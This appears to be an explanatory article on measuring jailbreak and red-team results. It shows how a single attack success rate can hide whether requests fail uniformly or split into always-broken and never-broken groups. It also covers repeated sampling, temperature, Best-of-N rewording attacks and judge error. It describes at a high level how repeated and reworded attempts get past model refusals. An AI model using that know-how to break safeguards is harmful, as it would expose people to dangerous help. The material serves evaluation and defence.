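# Average attack success rates and the split they can hide: reporting jailbreak and red-team results as mixtures

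## What an average attack success rate can hide

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse, such as building a weapon. A jailbreak test measures how often attempts succeed. The tester takes a list of harmful requests, applies an attack to each one (a rewording, a translation, a fictional frame, or sometimes no change at all), sends the results to the target model, and has a judge decide whether each response counts as a success. The judge can be a person, but testers now routinely use another model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests that end in a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is slightly misleading, because it suggests a share of attacks when the published figures are shares of requests.

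Readers often see only a single number of this kind. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a security company's public record of safety tests, gives each of 54 models one figure for how well it holds up against attacks seeking help with chemical weapons. The figure, which is the chance of a break within one attempt, is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Taken alone, 5.7% could mean that every request gets through about one time in eighteen, or that about one request in eighteen gets through every time and the rest never do.

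Papers use the word "prompt" for several things, so this section separates three terms. A request is one harmful task in the test set, however it is worded. A prompt is the exact text sent to the model, which may be the original request or an attacked version of it. A draw consists of sending one prompt, generating one response and recording one verdict. Language models generate text partly at random, and many attacks also have a random part, so two draws on the same request can end differently.

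The success rate of a request, θ, is the probability that a single draw on it succeeds. An exact prompt also has a success rate, which can differ from the request's because an attack that rewords the request on every draw averages over many prompts. In the worked example below, θ is always the success rate of a request.

ASR@1 is the average of θ over the test set, which is the expected share of requests on which a single draw succeeds. ASR@N is the expected share of requests on which at least one of N draws succeeds, which some authors call coverage. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, note that "ASR" without a suffix usually means ASR@1.

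### Three models with the same score

Take a test set of 100 requests and three imaginary models, each with an ASR@1 of 20%.

In model A, every request has θ = 0.2, so no request is easier or harder than another, and each draw succeeds independently with probability 0.2.

In model B, 20 requests have θ = 1 and 80 have θ = 0, so the same 20 succeed every time and the other 80 always fail.

In model C, θ varies smoothly from request to request, following a curve called the Beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 0.8. About 59 of the 100 requests have a θ below 0.1, about 4 have a θ above 0.9, and the remaining 37 or so lie somewhere between. (A real sample of 100 requests from this curve would not average exactly 0.2, so the figures for model C are expected values.)

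A mixture describes a test set as groups with different success rates, each making up a given share of the set. Model B's results are a mixture of two groups, with shares of 20% and 80%. Model A's results have only one group, and model C's have so many small groups that their success rates form a continuous curve.

### What happens when the attacker tries again

Consider one request with success rate θ. A single draw on it fails with probability 1 − θ. If the draws are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − θ)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − θ)^N. Averaging over the test set gives

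ASR@N = 1 − E[(1 − θ)^N],

where E stands for the average over requests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derive the same expression for jailbreaks and for mathematics problems. The order of operations matters: the power comes first and the averaging afterwards.

For model A, where all requests are alike, ASR@10 is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. For model B, (1 − θ)^N is 0 for the 20 weak requests and 1 for the other 80, whatever N is, so the answer stays at 20% forever. Model C takes slightly more work. Feng and colleagues give the exact average for a Beta distribution in terms of gamma functions, and for whole numbers of draws it reduces to a simple product. With parameters 0.2 and 0.8, the share of requests still unbroken after N draws is

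(0.8/1) × (1.8/2) × (2.8/3) × … , with N factors.

Each factor is the chance that a request that has survived every draw so far survives the next one. The factors rise from 80% to 90%, 93% and 95%, and reach 98% by the tenth draw. They rise because the easy requests drop out early, leaving a larger share of hard ones, and not because any individual request gets harder.

| | Model A (all θ = 0.2) | Model B (20 always, 80 never) | Model C (Beta) |
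| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASR@1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| ASR@2 | 36% | 20% | 28% |
| ASR@10 | 89% | 20% | 46% |
| ASR@100 | about 100% | 20% | 66% |
| Draws per request to reach 90% | 11 | never | about 47,000 |

Chouldechova and colleagues measured something close to this in real models, coincidentally at nearly the same average. They gave 100 harmful prompts to the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, under 49 settings for how the model picks its words, and collected 49 responses to each prompt in each setting. The average success rate on a single response stayed around 20% across settings, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the word choice is). But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature.

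Their histograms of success rates for individual prompts show why. As the temperature rose, many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others rose from a success rate of effectively zero to slightly above it. These changes cancelled in the average, but the chance of at least one success in 49 responses still rose, because 1 − (1 − θ)^49 increases steeply just above zero. A prompt with θ = 0.02 succeeds at least once in 49 draws about 63% of the time. In the example's terms, the models moved away from B and some way toward A while ASR@1 hardly changed.

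The suffix on "ASR" therefore matters. Chouldechova and colleagues critique a comparison by Huang and colleagues (2023), who reported 89% for their own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival method. The 89% was based on 392 responses per request and the 31% on one. A request with a 1% chance of success per response (θ) has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent draws, so the two percentages measure different things.

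Rankings can also reverse as N grows. Feng and colleagues ran two attacks against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on the 159 requests of HarmBench, a standard test set. One made small random changes to the text, and the other used a model trained to write adversarial additions. The random changes had the lower ASR@1 but were ahead by N = 15. If each attack had the same success rate θ on every request, the attack with the higher θ would stay ahead at every N, because 1 − (1 − θ)^N increases with θ. The reversal is therefore evidence that success rates differ between requests under at least one of the attacks.

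### Why the average gives only an upper bound

If a reader has only the published average and puts it into the formula for a single request, 1 − (1 − ASR@1)^N, the result may be too high but is never too low. For a score of 20% and ten draws, the formula gives 89%, which is right for model A and far too high for B and C.

The reason is that (1 − θ)^N, plotted against θ, is a convex curve: it sags below the straight line between any two of its points. Take two requests and ten draws. If both have θ = 0.2, each succeeds at least once with probability 0.89. If instead one has θ = 0 and the other θ = 0.4, the average θ is still 0.2, but the hard request contributes nothing and the easy one contributes 0.99, for an average of 0.50. Raising the easy request from 0.2 to 0.4 gained very little, since it was nearly certain to fall within ten draws anyway, and lowering the hard one to zero lost everything.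 The general statement is Jensen's inequality, which for a convex curve gives

E[(1 − θ)^N] ≥ (1 − E[θ])^N, and so ASR@N ≤ 1 − (1 − ASR@1)^N.

For two or more draws, the two sides are equal only when every request has the same θ. More draws cannot lower the share of broken requests, so ASR@N is at least ASR@1, and for model B the two are equal. An ASR@1 of 20% is therefore compatible with any ASR@10 between 20% and 89%.

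Published results on prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in the material an AI system reads, allow a rough check of the bound. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. Putting 4.7% into the formula gives about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The reported rate is not far below the bound at ten attempts, but far below it at a hundred.

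The successor model, Claude Opus 4.6, comes even closer to the worked example. VentureBeat reported that when the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If every case had been equally vulnerable, the rate would have reached practically 100%, and an all-or-nothing split would have kept it at 17.8%. Model C reaches about 70% after 200 draws.

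The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts in such tests may not be. However, an attacker who learned from each failure would raise the later figures. The shortfall most likely means that some cases are much harder than others, or that repeated attempts on the same case tend to fail together. Outsiders can make this comparison only when a developer publishes results for more than one number of attempts. A mid-2026 VentureBeat comparison listed Anthropic as publishing such results and OpenAI as giving a single score, and it found no such breakdown from Google or Meta.

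The bound also applies to the true ASR@1, which a test only estimates. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with no attack at all. None succeeded with one response per request, but with 100 responses per request the success rate was 50%, according to the same judging model. Using the observed 0% in the bound would have predicted 0% for any number of responses.

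This does not contradict the inequality. If every request had a θ of about 0.7%, half of them would succeed within 100 draws, and a single pass over all 50 would still produce no successes about 70% of the time. Many uneven mixtures would fit the two results equally well. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the single-request formula may not describe requests that differ in difficulty.

### Why one draw per request cannot reveal a split

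Suppose the tester samples each request independently from a large pool and makes one draw on it. Before the request is known, the chance of success is the average of θ over the pool, which is 0.2 for all three models. The verdicts are independent, so the number of successes in 100 follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. This holds even though the outcomes depend entirely on luck for model A and entirely on the choice of requests for model B. Every possible set of verdicts has the same probability under all three models, so no statistical method can use those verdicts to tell the models apart.

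In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats test questions as a sample from a larger population and splits the variance of a score into two parts, one from differences between questions and the other from randomness in the answers to a given question. When scores are 0 or 1 and average 0.2, the total variance is always 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. In model A all of it comes from randomness within requests, in model B all of it comes from differences between requests, and in model C each source contributes 0.08. (The share that comes from differences between requests is called the intraclass correlation.) The usual standard error depends only on the total variance, so it is 4 percentage points for all three models.

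If the tester has sorted the requests by topic, trying each request once may show that fraud requests succeed more often than weapons requests, but it cannot show whether requests within a topic are equally likely to succeed. This limits what anyone can learn from published data, because several mainstream benchmarks sample each prompt only once, as *Distillability of LLM Security Logic* (2025) observes.

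If each request is drawn twice, the two draws disagree when one succeeds and the other fails. For a request with success probability θ, each order of success and failure has probability θ(1 − θ), so the expected share of disagreeing pairs is 2E[θ(1 − θ)].

| Out of 100 requests, two draws each | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both draws succeed | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| The draws disagree | 32 | 0 | 16 |
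| Both draws fail | 64 | 80 | 72 |

The average success rate is 20% in every column, but the middle row differs between models. That row also gives the variance of θ, which equals m(1 − m) minus half the share of disagreeing pairs, where m is the average success rate. With 100 requests, the 32 typically varies by about 5 by chance and the 16 by about 4, so a test of ordinary size will usually distinguish A from C. A single disagreement rules out model B if the judge makes no mistakes.

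*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) applies the same reasoning to a large collection of possibly biased coins. If each coin is flipped twice, and heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails each turn up for about a quarter of the coins, nearly all the coins must be close to fair, because if their biases varied much, more of the pairs would match.

With t draws per item, the results give no information about the distribution of θ beyond its first t moments (the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θ^t). One draw gives the mean and two add the variance, but distributions with different shapes can share both. For example, a test set in which a third of the requests have θ = 0.6 and the rest have θ = 0 has the same mean and variance as model C, and therefore the same table of paired draws (12, 16 and 72). Yet its ASR@100 is 33%, half that of model C. Two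 draws per request are enough to detect that requests differ, but not nearly enough to predict what a persistent attacker would achieve.

With more draws per request, a histogram of each request's observed success rate can mislead in the other direction, by suggesting a split that doesn't exist. In model A, with five draws each, about 33 of the 100 requests would show no successes and look like a safe group, although the test set has none. Tian and colleagues show that the histogram's error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of draws per item, however many items there are. A better method reaches 1/t if there are enough items. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) later proved that maximum likelihood, which picks the distribution that makes the observed counts most probable, has the best attainable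 worst-case accuracy, up to constant factors, when items far outnumber the draws on each.

### The shapes of the Beta distribution

Model C uses the Beta distribution because this one family includes most of the cases between A and B. Its density is proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1), where α and β are positive numbers. Its mean is m = α/(α + β) and its variance is m(1 − m)/(α + β + 1), so for a given mean, a smaller α + β gives a wider spread. With α and β kept in the ratio 1 to 4, the distribution approaches model B as both shrink toward zero and model A as both grow without limit.

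The parameter α controls the curve near θ = 0 and β controls it near θ = 1. Below 1, a parameter makes the curve shoot upward at its own end. With both below 1 the curve is U-shaped, with a peak at each end, and statisticians call such a two-peaked distribution bimodal. With α below 1 and β at 1 or more, it starts high at zero and falls all the way. With both above 1 it has a single peak somewhere in the middle. Here is one example of each, all with a mean of 20%:

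| Parameters (α, β) | Shape | Variance of θ | ASR@10 | ASR@100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2, 0.8 (model C) | U-shaped | 0.080 | 46% | 66% |
| 0.25, 1 | falling from zero | 0.071 | 50% | 71% |
| 4, 16 | single peak near 0.17 | 0.008 | 84% | about 100% |

The top two rows have similar variances and similar results under repeated attack, but only the U-shaped curve has a peak at θ = 1. Large variation between requests can come from two peaks, but it can just as well come from many requests near zero and a long thin tail of easier ones, with no group on which the attack succeeds every time. Even in model C the upper peak is small, with about 4 requests in 100 above 0.9.

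Feng and colleagues fitted Beta distributions to jailbreak test results and report that, for common attacks, α is often below 1 and β below 2. Beta distributions with these parameters can be U-shaped or fall steadily, so a wide spread alone isn't enough to call the results bimodal.

For an attacker who can make many draws, the part of the curve near zero matters most. Feng and colleagues show that when the number of draws N is large, the unbroken share of a Beta-distributed test set shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). In model C, with α = 0.2, halving the number of unbroken requests takes about 32 times as many draws.

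### What each model would mean for a defender

A developer facing model B needs to find out what the 20 weak requests have in common and fix it with further training or a filter aimed at that subject. The requests are easy to list because they succeed on every run. For the same reason, limiting retries would not help, since the attacker never needs a second try. It also matters a great deal which 20 requests they are, which the average doesn't show.

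Model A has no such list. The requests that succeed in one run do so by chance and are no weaker than the others, so there is no reason to train against those in particular. Retrying works on every request, so the developer has to lower θ for all of them, or make retrying harder by limiting the number of attempts and watching for accounts that keep asking. The limits would need to be strict, because ten tries per request already break 89 of the 100. In model C, limiting attackers to ten tries instead of a hundred would cut the broken share from 66% to 46%, but the few requests near θ = 1 would still need to be fixed individually.

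Suppose each developer improves the model until the headline score falls from 20% to 10%. Model B's developer fixes the model's responses to ten requests, and the attacker's success rate drops to 10% regardless of the number of tries. Model A's developer halves θ for every request, but ten tries still break 65% of the requests and a hundred tries break practically all of them.

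## Sending the same prompt again: consistent successes and consistent failures

To find out whether a prompt succeeds every time or only by luck, a tester has to send the exact same text repeatedly. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) did this in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* with prompts that had already worked once.

The attack by Hughes and colleagues makes small random changes to a harmful request and sends the altered version, repeating with new changes until a response counts as harmful or the attempts run out. Every attempt is therefore a new prompt. With up to 10,000 altered text versions of each of the 159 HarmBench requests, the attack got harmful responses to 78% of the requests from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 89% from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers also tried images and speech. They then took prompts that had produced a harmful response and sent each one 100 more times unchanged.

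At temperature 1, these prompts succeeded again in 30% of draws on average for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. The results for text were:

| Success rate when resending a text prompt that had worked | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% |
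| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| Plain average of the six | 28.6% | 32.8% |

The last row is a recalculation because the paper's averages are inconsistent. The main text gives 30% for temperature 1, while the table's caption gives 32% for temperature 1 and 47% for temperature 0. The 30% is probably an average over prompts, because weighting each model by the share of requests the attack broke gives 30% at temperature 1 and 34% at temperature 0. The 47% looks like a mistake, since only the two Claude models are close to it. The introduction gives "approximately 20%", which may pool text, images and audio. The image figure is consistent with the average of 24.6% across six models. The audio figure comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash alone, with 200 repeats per prompt. Its median was only about 2%, so a few prompts that reliably succeed account for most of the 15%.

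Lowering the temperature raised the plain average for text by only about four points but greatly changed the distribution. At temperature 0, the success rates were bimodal, with prompts tending to either succeed or fail nearly every time.

### Why one success overstates a prompt's success rate

A prompt that succeeded in its only draw has an observed success rate of 100%. Some of that is luck, which doesn't carry over to the next draw. The 100 repeats are fresh draws, so they give a fair estimate of θ for the prompts that Hughes and colleagues selected.

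Those prompts are still not typical of the altered versions. The search picks versions at random and stops at the first success, so a version with θ = 0.4 is four times as likely to stop it as a version with θ = 0.1. If m is the average θ over all altered versions of a request, the average θ of the version that stops the search is

E[θ²] / E[θ] = m + Var(θ)/m.

When all versions are equally good, the variance is zero and the selected prompt succeeds again at the request's own rate, m. The more the versions differ, the more the selected prompt's repeat success rate exceeds m.

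In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) measured altered versions without selecting them first. For each of 400 requests, Biroli made 100 versions by adding random noise to the model's numerical representation of the text, then drew 300 responses to each version at temperature 1. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, the θ values for a typical request's versions roughly follow a Beta distribution with parameters 0.41 and 8, which has a mean of 4.9%. On that curve, about 39% of versions have a θ below 1%, and fewer than one in a thousand have one above 50%.

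Selecting prompts that succeeded once adds 1 to the first parameter, which raises the mean to 15%. An attacker who tested only those prompts would overestimate the typical version by a factor of three. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) proposes accepting a prompt only after several successes in a row, because a single success lets in prompts that worked by chance. On Biroli's curve, requiring ten in a row would select prompts with an average θ of about 57%.

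The models that Hughes and colleagues resampled are now two years old, and the 2026 work mostly uses small open-weight models, so the percentages in the table are best read as historical results. Biroli cites commercial providers' terms of service as an obstacle to jailbreak experiments on proprietary models, as do Monteuuis and colleagues.

### What temperature does to the split

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores the possible next tokens, and the software running it divides the scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. Suppose, as a simplification, that the first token settles whether the model refuses or complies, and that there are only two candidates. If complying has probability p at temperature 1, then at temperature T it has probability

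p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)).

A prompt that succeeds 30% of the time at temperature 1 succeeds 16% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 3% at 0.25. A prompt that starts at 60% rises to 69% and then 84%. At temperature 0 the software takes the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding), so the first prompt never succeeds and the second always does. The average over many prompts may hardly change, because some success rates rise while others fall.

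This makes the two peaks at temperature 0 much less surprising. If the same text always produces the same response and the judge is consistent, θ can only be 0 or 1. The informative part is how many prompts fall at each value. Going by the plain average, only about a third of the selected text prompts had a harmful greedy response.

Real responses depend on more than one token, but the opening does matter a lot. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) found that 87 of the 91 greedy refusals by a Qwen2.5 model on a set of harmful prompts began with the same few words. At temperature 2, which is far above normal use, 43% of responses to prompts that the models refused under greedy decoding left the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of those no longer matched any known refusal opening. (That doesn't make them harmful, since a response can also wander off into something useless.)

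The effect on the average differs between attacks. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), one attack's success rate rose from 2% at temperature 0 to 20% at temperature 1. The two-token picture predicts such a rise when most prompts have a θ below one half, because greedy decoding gives all of those prompts a success rate of zero. *Tail-Aware Adversarial Attacks* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference across its experiments, where 16.4% of greedy responses and 14.1% of single responses drawn at random succeeded.

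The similar averages in that work hide a lot of randomness within prompts. For one attack on Google's Gemma 3 1B, the success rate was 25% with one random response per attacked prompt and 73% with 50 responses to the same prompt. If each prompt had always succeeded or always failed, the rate would have stayed at 25%. Beyer and colleagues report that the harm scores of individual responses often have two or three peaks, with clusters for refusals, irrelevant answers and harmful answers. A single prompt with θ = 0.5 can produce two of these clusters, so peaks in the scores are not evidence of peaks in θ.

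Temperature 0 is also not fully deterministic in practice, especially over a remote interface. Computers store the scores with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. A provider's server processes many users' prompts in batches, and the batch's contents affect the order of the additions. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the rounding can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the response is then generated from that different token.

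*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reran a fixed set of prompts with greedy decoding. Only 12% to 58% of responses were identical between runs, but just 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts changed. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Anthropic models through a commercial interface, also at temperature 0. The responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The wording evidently varies far more than the verdict, so most prompts should have success rates close to 0 or 1, with a few near-ties in between.

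### Prompts that nobody selected

Hughes and colleagues resampled only prompts that had succeeded at least once, which leaves out the prompts that never work. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, first posted in December 2025, instead started with harmful requests in their original wording and no attack, so each request had exactly one prompt.

Larsen tested four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 requests from HarmBench and a similar test set, AdvBench. Each prompt was run on each model at temperatures 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with five random seeds (starting numbers for the random generator) at each temperature. This gave 20 responses per prompt from each model and 70,080 in all. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The stability index of a prompt is the share of its 20 responses that have the most common label. It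 ranges from about one third, when the three labels are about equally common, to 1, when all 20 responses have the same label. Larsen counts a prompt as unstable if its index is below 0.8.

Between 72% and 82% of prompts, depending on the model, got the same label all 20 times. Most of these were consistent refusals, since 79% to 93% of all responses were refusals. The remaining prompts flipped, meaning that at least one label differed. Larsen also counted flips within the five responses at each temperature:

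| Share of prompts that flip in five draws | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| Temperature 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| Temperature 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

The average flip rate rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. Some of the flips at temperature 0 came from the hardware effects just described, and some from a judge that occasionally gave different labels to identical responses. Using three labels instead of two also added flips. Over all 20 responses, the average flip rate was 24.9% with three labels, 17.8% when partial compliance was counted as compliance, and 11.4% when it was counted as refusal.

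A flip rate also depends on the number of draws. With only two possible verdicts, a prompt flips within k draws with probability 1 − θ^k − (1 − θ)^k. A prompt with θ = 0.05 flips 23% of the time in five draws and 64% of the time in twenty, so some prompts that appear to be refused consistently would probably succeed at least once with more draws. Nguyen and colleagues drew 100 responses to each unattacked request at temperature 0.8 and got at least one success on half of the requests, according to a model judge.

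Larsen's results have one large peak, at consistent refusal, and no sign of a matching peak at consistent compliance. Within each model, prompts with more compliance were less stable (the rank correlation was between −0.47 and −0.70). If each model had always complied with some prompts and always refused the rest, every prompt would have had a stability index of 1 and there would have been no such correlation.

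Many of the unstable prompts are requests whose harmfulness is debatable. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, with full compliance in 46% of responses. None of the 15 self-harm requests was unstable.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, drew 100 responses per prompt and reports a failure rate of 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. Broadwater treats the failures at temperature 0 as evidence that unsafe behavior is random even under cautious settings, but a few prompts that fail on every draw could produce the same average. Distinguishing between these explanations requires the failure counts for individual prompts.

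### The same request in other words

A prompt can be all-or-nothing while the request behind it has a middling success rate, because each rewording is a new prompt. Take a request with 100 possible rewordings, of which 30 always succeed and 70 never do. An attacker who picks a rewording at random on every draw succeeds 30% of the time, so the request has θ = 0.3, although no single prompt has a θ anywhere near 0.3. Compare a second request on which all 100 rewordings succeed 30% of the time:

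| | 30 rewordings always work, 70 never | Every rewording works 30% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate of the request | 30% | 30% |
| At least one success in 10 draws, new random rewording each time | 97% | 97% |
| At least one success in 10 draws, one random rewording throughout | 30% | 97% |
| Success when resending a rewording that has just worked | 100% | 30% |

An attacker or tester who rewords the prompt on every attempt cannot tell the two requests apart. Only resending identical text separates them. Limiting attackers to identical retries helps a defender a lot on the first request and not at all on the second. Blocking the exact wordings that have worked is also more useful on the first request, because each blocked wording was certain to succeed.

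When Hughes and colleagues sent each unaltered text request 500 times at temperature 0, success didn't grow with repetition on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. But the full attack, which altered the request on every draw, still worked well at temperature 0 because the random changes supplied the variation that greedy decoding had removed. After 10,000 draws, its success rate was between 0.7 percentage points (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro) lower than at temperature 1.

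Even tiny changes can create a new prompt in this sense. In the audio tests, resending the same file succeeded 14.6% of the time. Regenerating the file so that it sounded identical but had slightly different waveform values cut this to 9.7%, and adding a spoken "please" and "thanks" cut it to 2.5%. The selection effect again explains some of this drop, since the original file was chosen because it had succeeded and the modified ones weren't.

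At temperature 1, the altered text prompts lie somewhere between the two columns of the table. Of the requests that the attack eventually broke on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, only about 43% were broken within the first 50 versions. If all versions of a request were equally likely to succeed, the other 57% would mostly have success rates of a few percent at best. The average success rate on resending could then hardly reach the observed 46%, even if the easy 43% succeeded every time. So the versions of a request must differ considerably in how often they succeed. But it can't be that each version either always succeeds or always fails, because then the average would have been close to 100%.

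For requests, neither experiment found two peaks. Hughes and colleagues report that the number of draws needed to break a request was spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, which they take as a sign of gradually increasing difficulty with no separate groups. Biroli's larger set of repeats agrees: the logarithms of the requests' success rates follow a bell curve. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct the middle two thirds of requests have a θ between about 2.7% and 8%, and on the 7-billion-parameter version between about 0.2% and 7%. (The judge behind those figures was lenient, so the levels are too high, but a stricter judge left the general pattern in place.)

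Larsen's experiment used only one wording for each request, so it cannot settle what happens at the level of requests. It shows that exact prompts cluster at refusal, and that this clustering weakens as the temperature rises. The two-peaked result of Hughes and colleagues also applies to exact prompts, but only to ones selected because they had worked, and only at temperature 0.

A benchmark that uses temperature 0 and one wording per request will therefore tend to produce results like model B's in the worked example, with the same requests succeeding on every rerun. This would happen even if every request had a 30% success rate under rewording. The model's developer could fix its responses to exactly the prompts that succeeded, and an attacker who reworded those prompts would still have almost as good a chance as before.

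## How an unreliable judge changes the picture

A judge decided which responses were harmful in the experiments so far, so the success rates include the judge's mistakes. In this section, θ is the probability that a single draw on a request produces a response that really is harmful by the test's definition. The observed rate is the probability that the judge counts a draw as a success.

A judge can miss a harmful response or raise a false alarm over a harmless one. If both kinds of error occur at fixed rates, then

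observed rate = θ(1 − miss rate) + (1 − θ)(false alarm rate).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive this formula for any yes-or-no judgment. A request with θ = 0 has an observed rate equal to the false alarm rate, and a request with θ = 1 has an observed rate of one minus the miss rate. The observed rates of model B's two groups therefore move inward from 0 and 1.

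If a request never succeeds, a judge with a 1% false alarm rate will rarely get a single draw wrong. But over 100 independent draws, the chance of no false alarm is 0.99^100, or 37%, so the tester has a 63% chance of counting the request as broken. With 10,000 draws per request, the limit Hughes and colleagues used, a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 has the same effect.

Here is model B (20 requests that always succeed and 80 that never do) as seen through a judge that misses 10% of harmful responses and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others:

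| Share of requests in model B | True | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on one draw | 20% | 19% |
| At least one success in 10 draws | 20% | 28% |
| At least one success in 100 draws | 20% | 71% |
| Success on all 10 draws | 20% | 7% |

The one-draw average is nearly right because the two kinds of error almost cancel. The 100-draw figure is badly wrong. It is close to model C's true 66%, so a tester who looked only at that row could easily mistake an all-or-nothing test set for one with smoothly varying success rates.

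Lee and colleagues correct the average by solving the formula for θ. They estimate the two error rates from a sample that people have also labelled, subtract the false alarm rate from the observed rate, and divide by one minus the sum of the two error rates. For model B that gives (18.8 − 1)/(100 − 10 − 1), which is 20%. In one of their examples, with a false alarm rate of 30% and a miss rate of 10%, estimating the average with an interval 10 points wide takes about 200 labelled responses. Correcting each request separately would need labels for each request, because the judge may not err equally often on all of them.

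### Random errors and repeated errors

Suppose none of 100 requests ever succeeds, the tester samples 100 responses to each, and the judge gets 1% of the verdicts wrong. If the errors fall at random, about 63 requests show at least one success, and their observed rates are mostly 1% or 2%. If the judge misreads every response to one request and makes no errors on the other 99 requests, that one appears to succeed every time and the rest never do. The average is 1% in both cases, but in the second the tester would report a completely reliable jailbreak that doesn't exist.

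Model judges make both kinds of error. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often two small OpenAI models changed their verdicts when repeating a judgment. At temperature 1, the flip rates were 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature 0, they fell to 2.8% and 7.9%, but GPT-4.1-mini still flipped on 7 of 29 questions, with a flip rate of 50% on one of them.

Setting the judge's temperature to 0 does not remove errors that repeat. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one response from each of six models to each of 400 HarmBench requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every response at temperature 0 under 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses labeled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the versions.

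Most of that instability concerned copyright. The share of copyright responses judged harmful moved by up to 39.6 points between versions, compared with 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and none for harassment. Copyright requests also flipped the most in Larsen's experiment. So the wording of the instructions matters most for requests where people would also disagree about the answer. Zhang had no human labels and doesn't say which version is the most accurate.

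A panel of judges helps only if its members make different mistakes. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) split up the variance in verdicts on saved responses from a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, because some judges are stricter overall than others. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular responses, and this is the part that can push a single request's measured success rate to 0 or 1.

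*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human labels and found several requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. The labels covered 6,642 responses that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful. People rated only 1,437 (22%) of them harmful. (The paper prints 78% next to that count, apparently because two percentages were swapped.) On a balanced selection from this set, the four judges did little better than guessing.

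The set leaves out plain refusals, which judges rarely get wrong, so that result is less damning than it sounds. But when a tester counts a request as broken after a single flagged response, the outcome depends on whether the flags are correct. In one comparison on Gemma 3 1B, the Best-of-N attack of Hughes and colleagues had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest once the rates were multiplied by the share of flags that people confirmed.

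### The same requests under different judges

The 50% success rate that Nguyen and colleagues found for unaltered requests to Llama 2, with 100 responses each, came from a model judge, Qwen3-30B, which scored how specific and convincing each answer was. They also tried keyword matching, which counts a response as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases, and a classifier trained on human preferences:

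| Judge | Requests with a success in 100 responses |
| --- | --- |
| Keyword matching | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Model judge | 50% |
| Informal reading by an author | about 42% |

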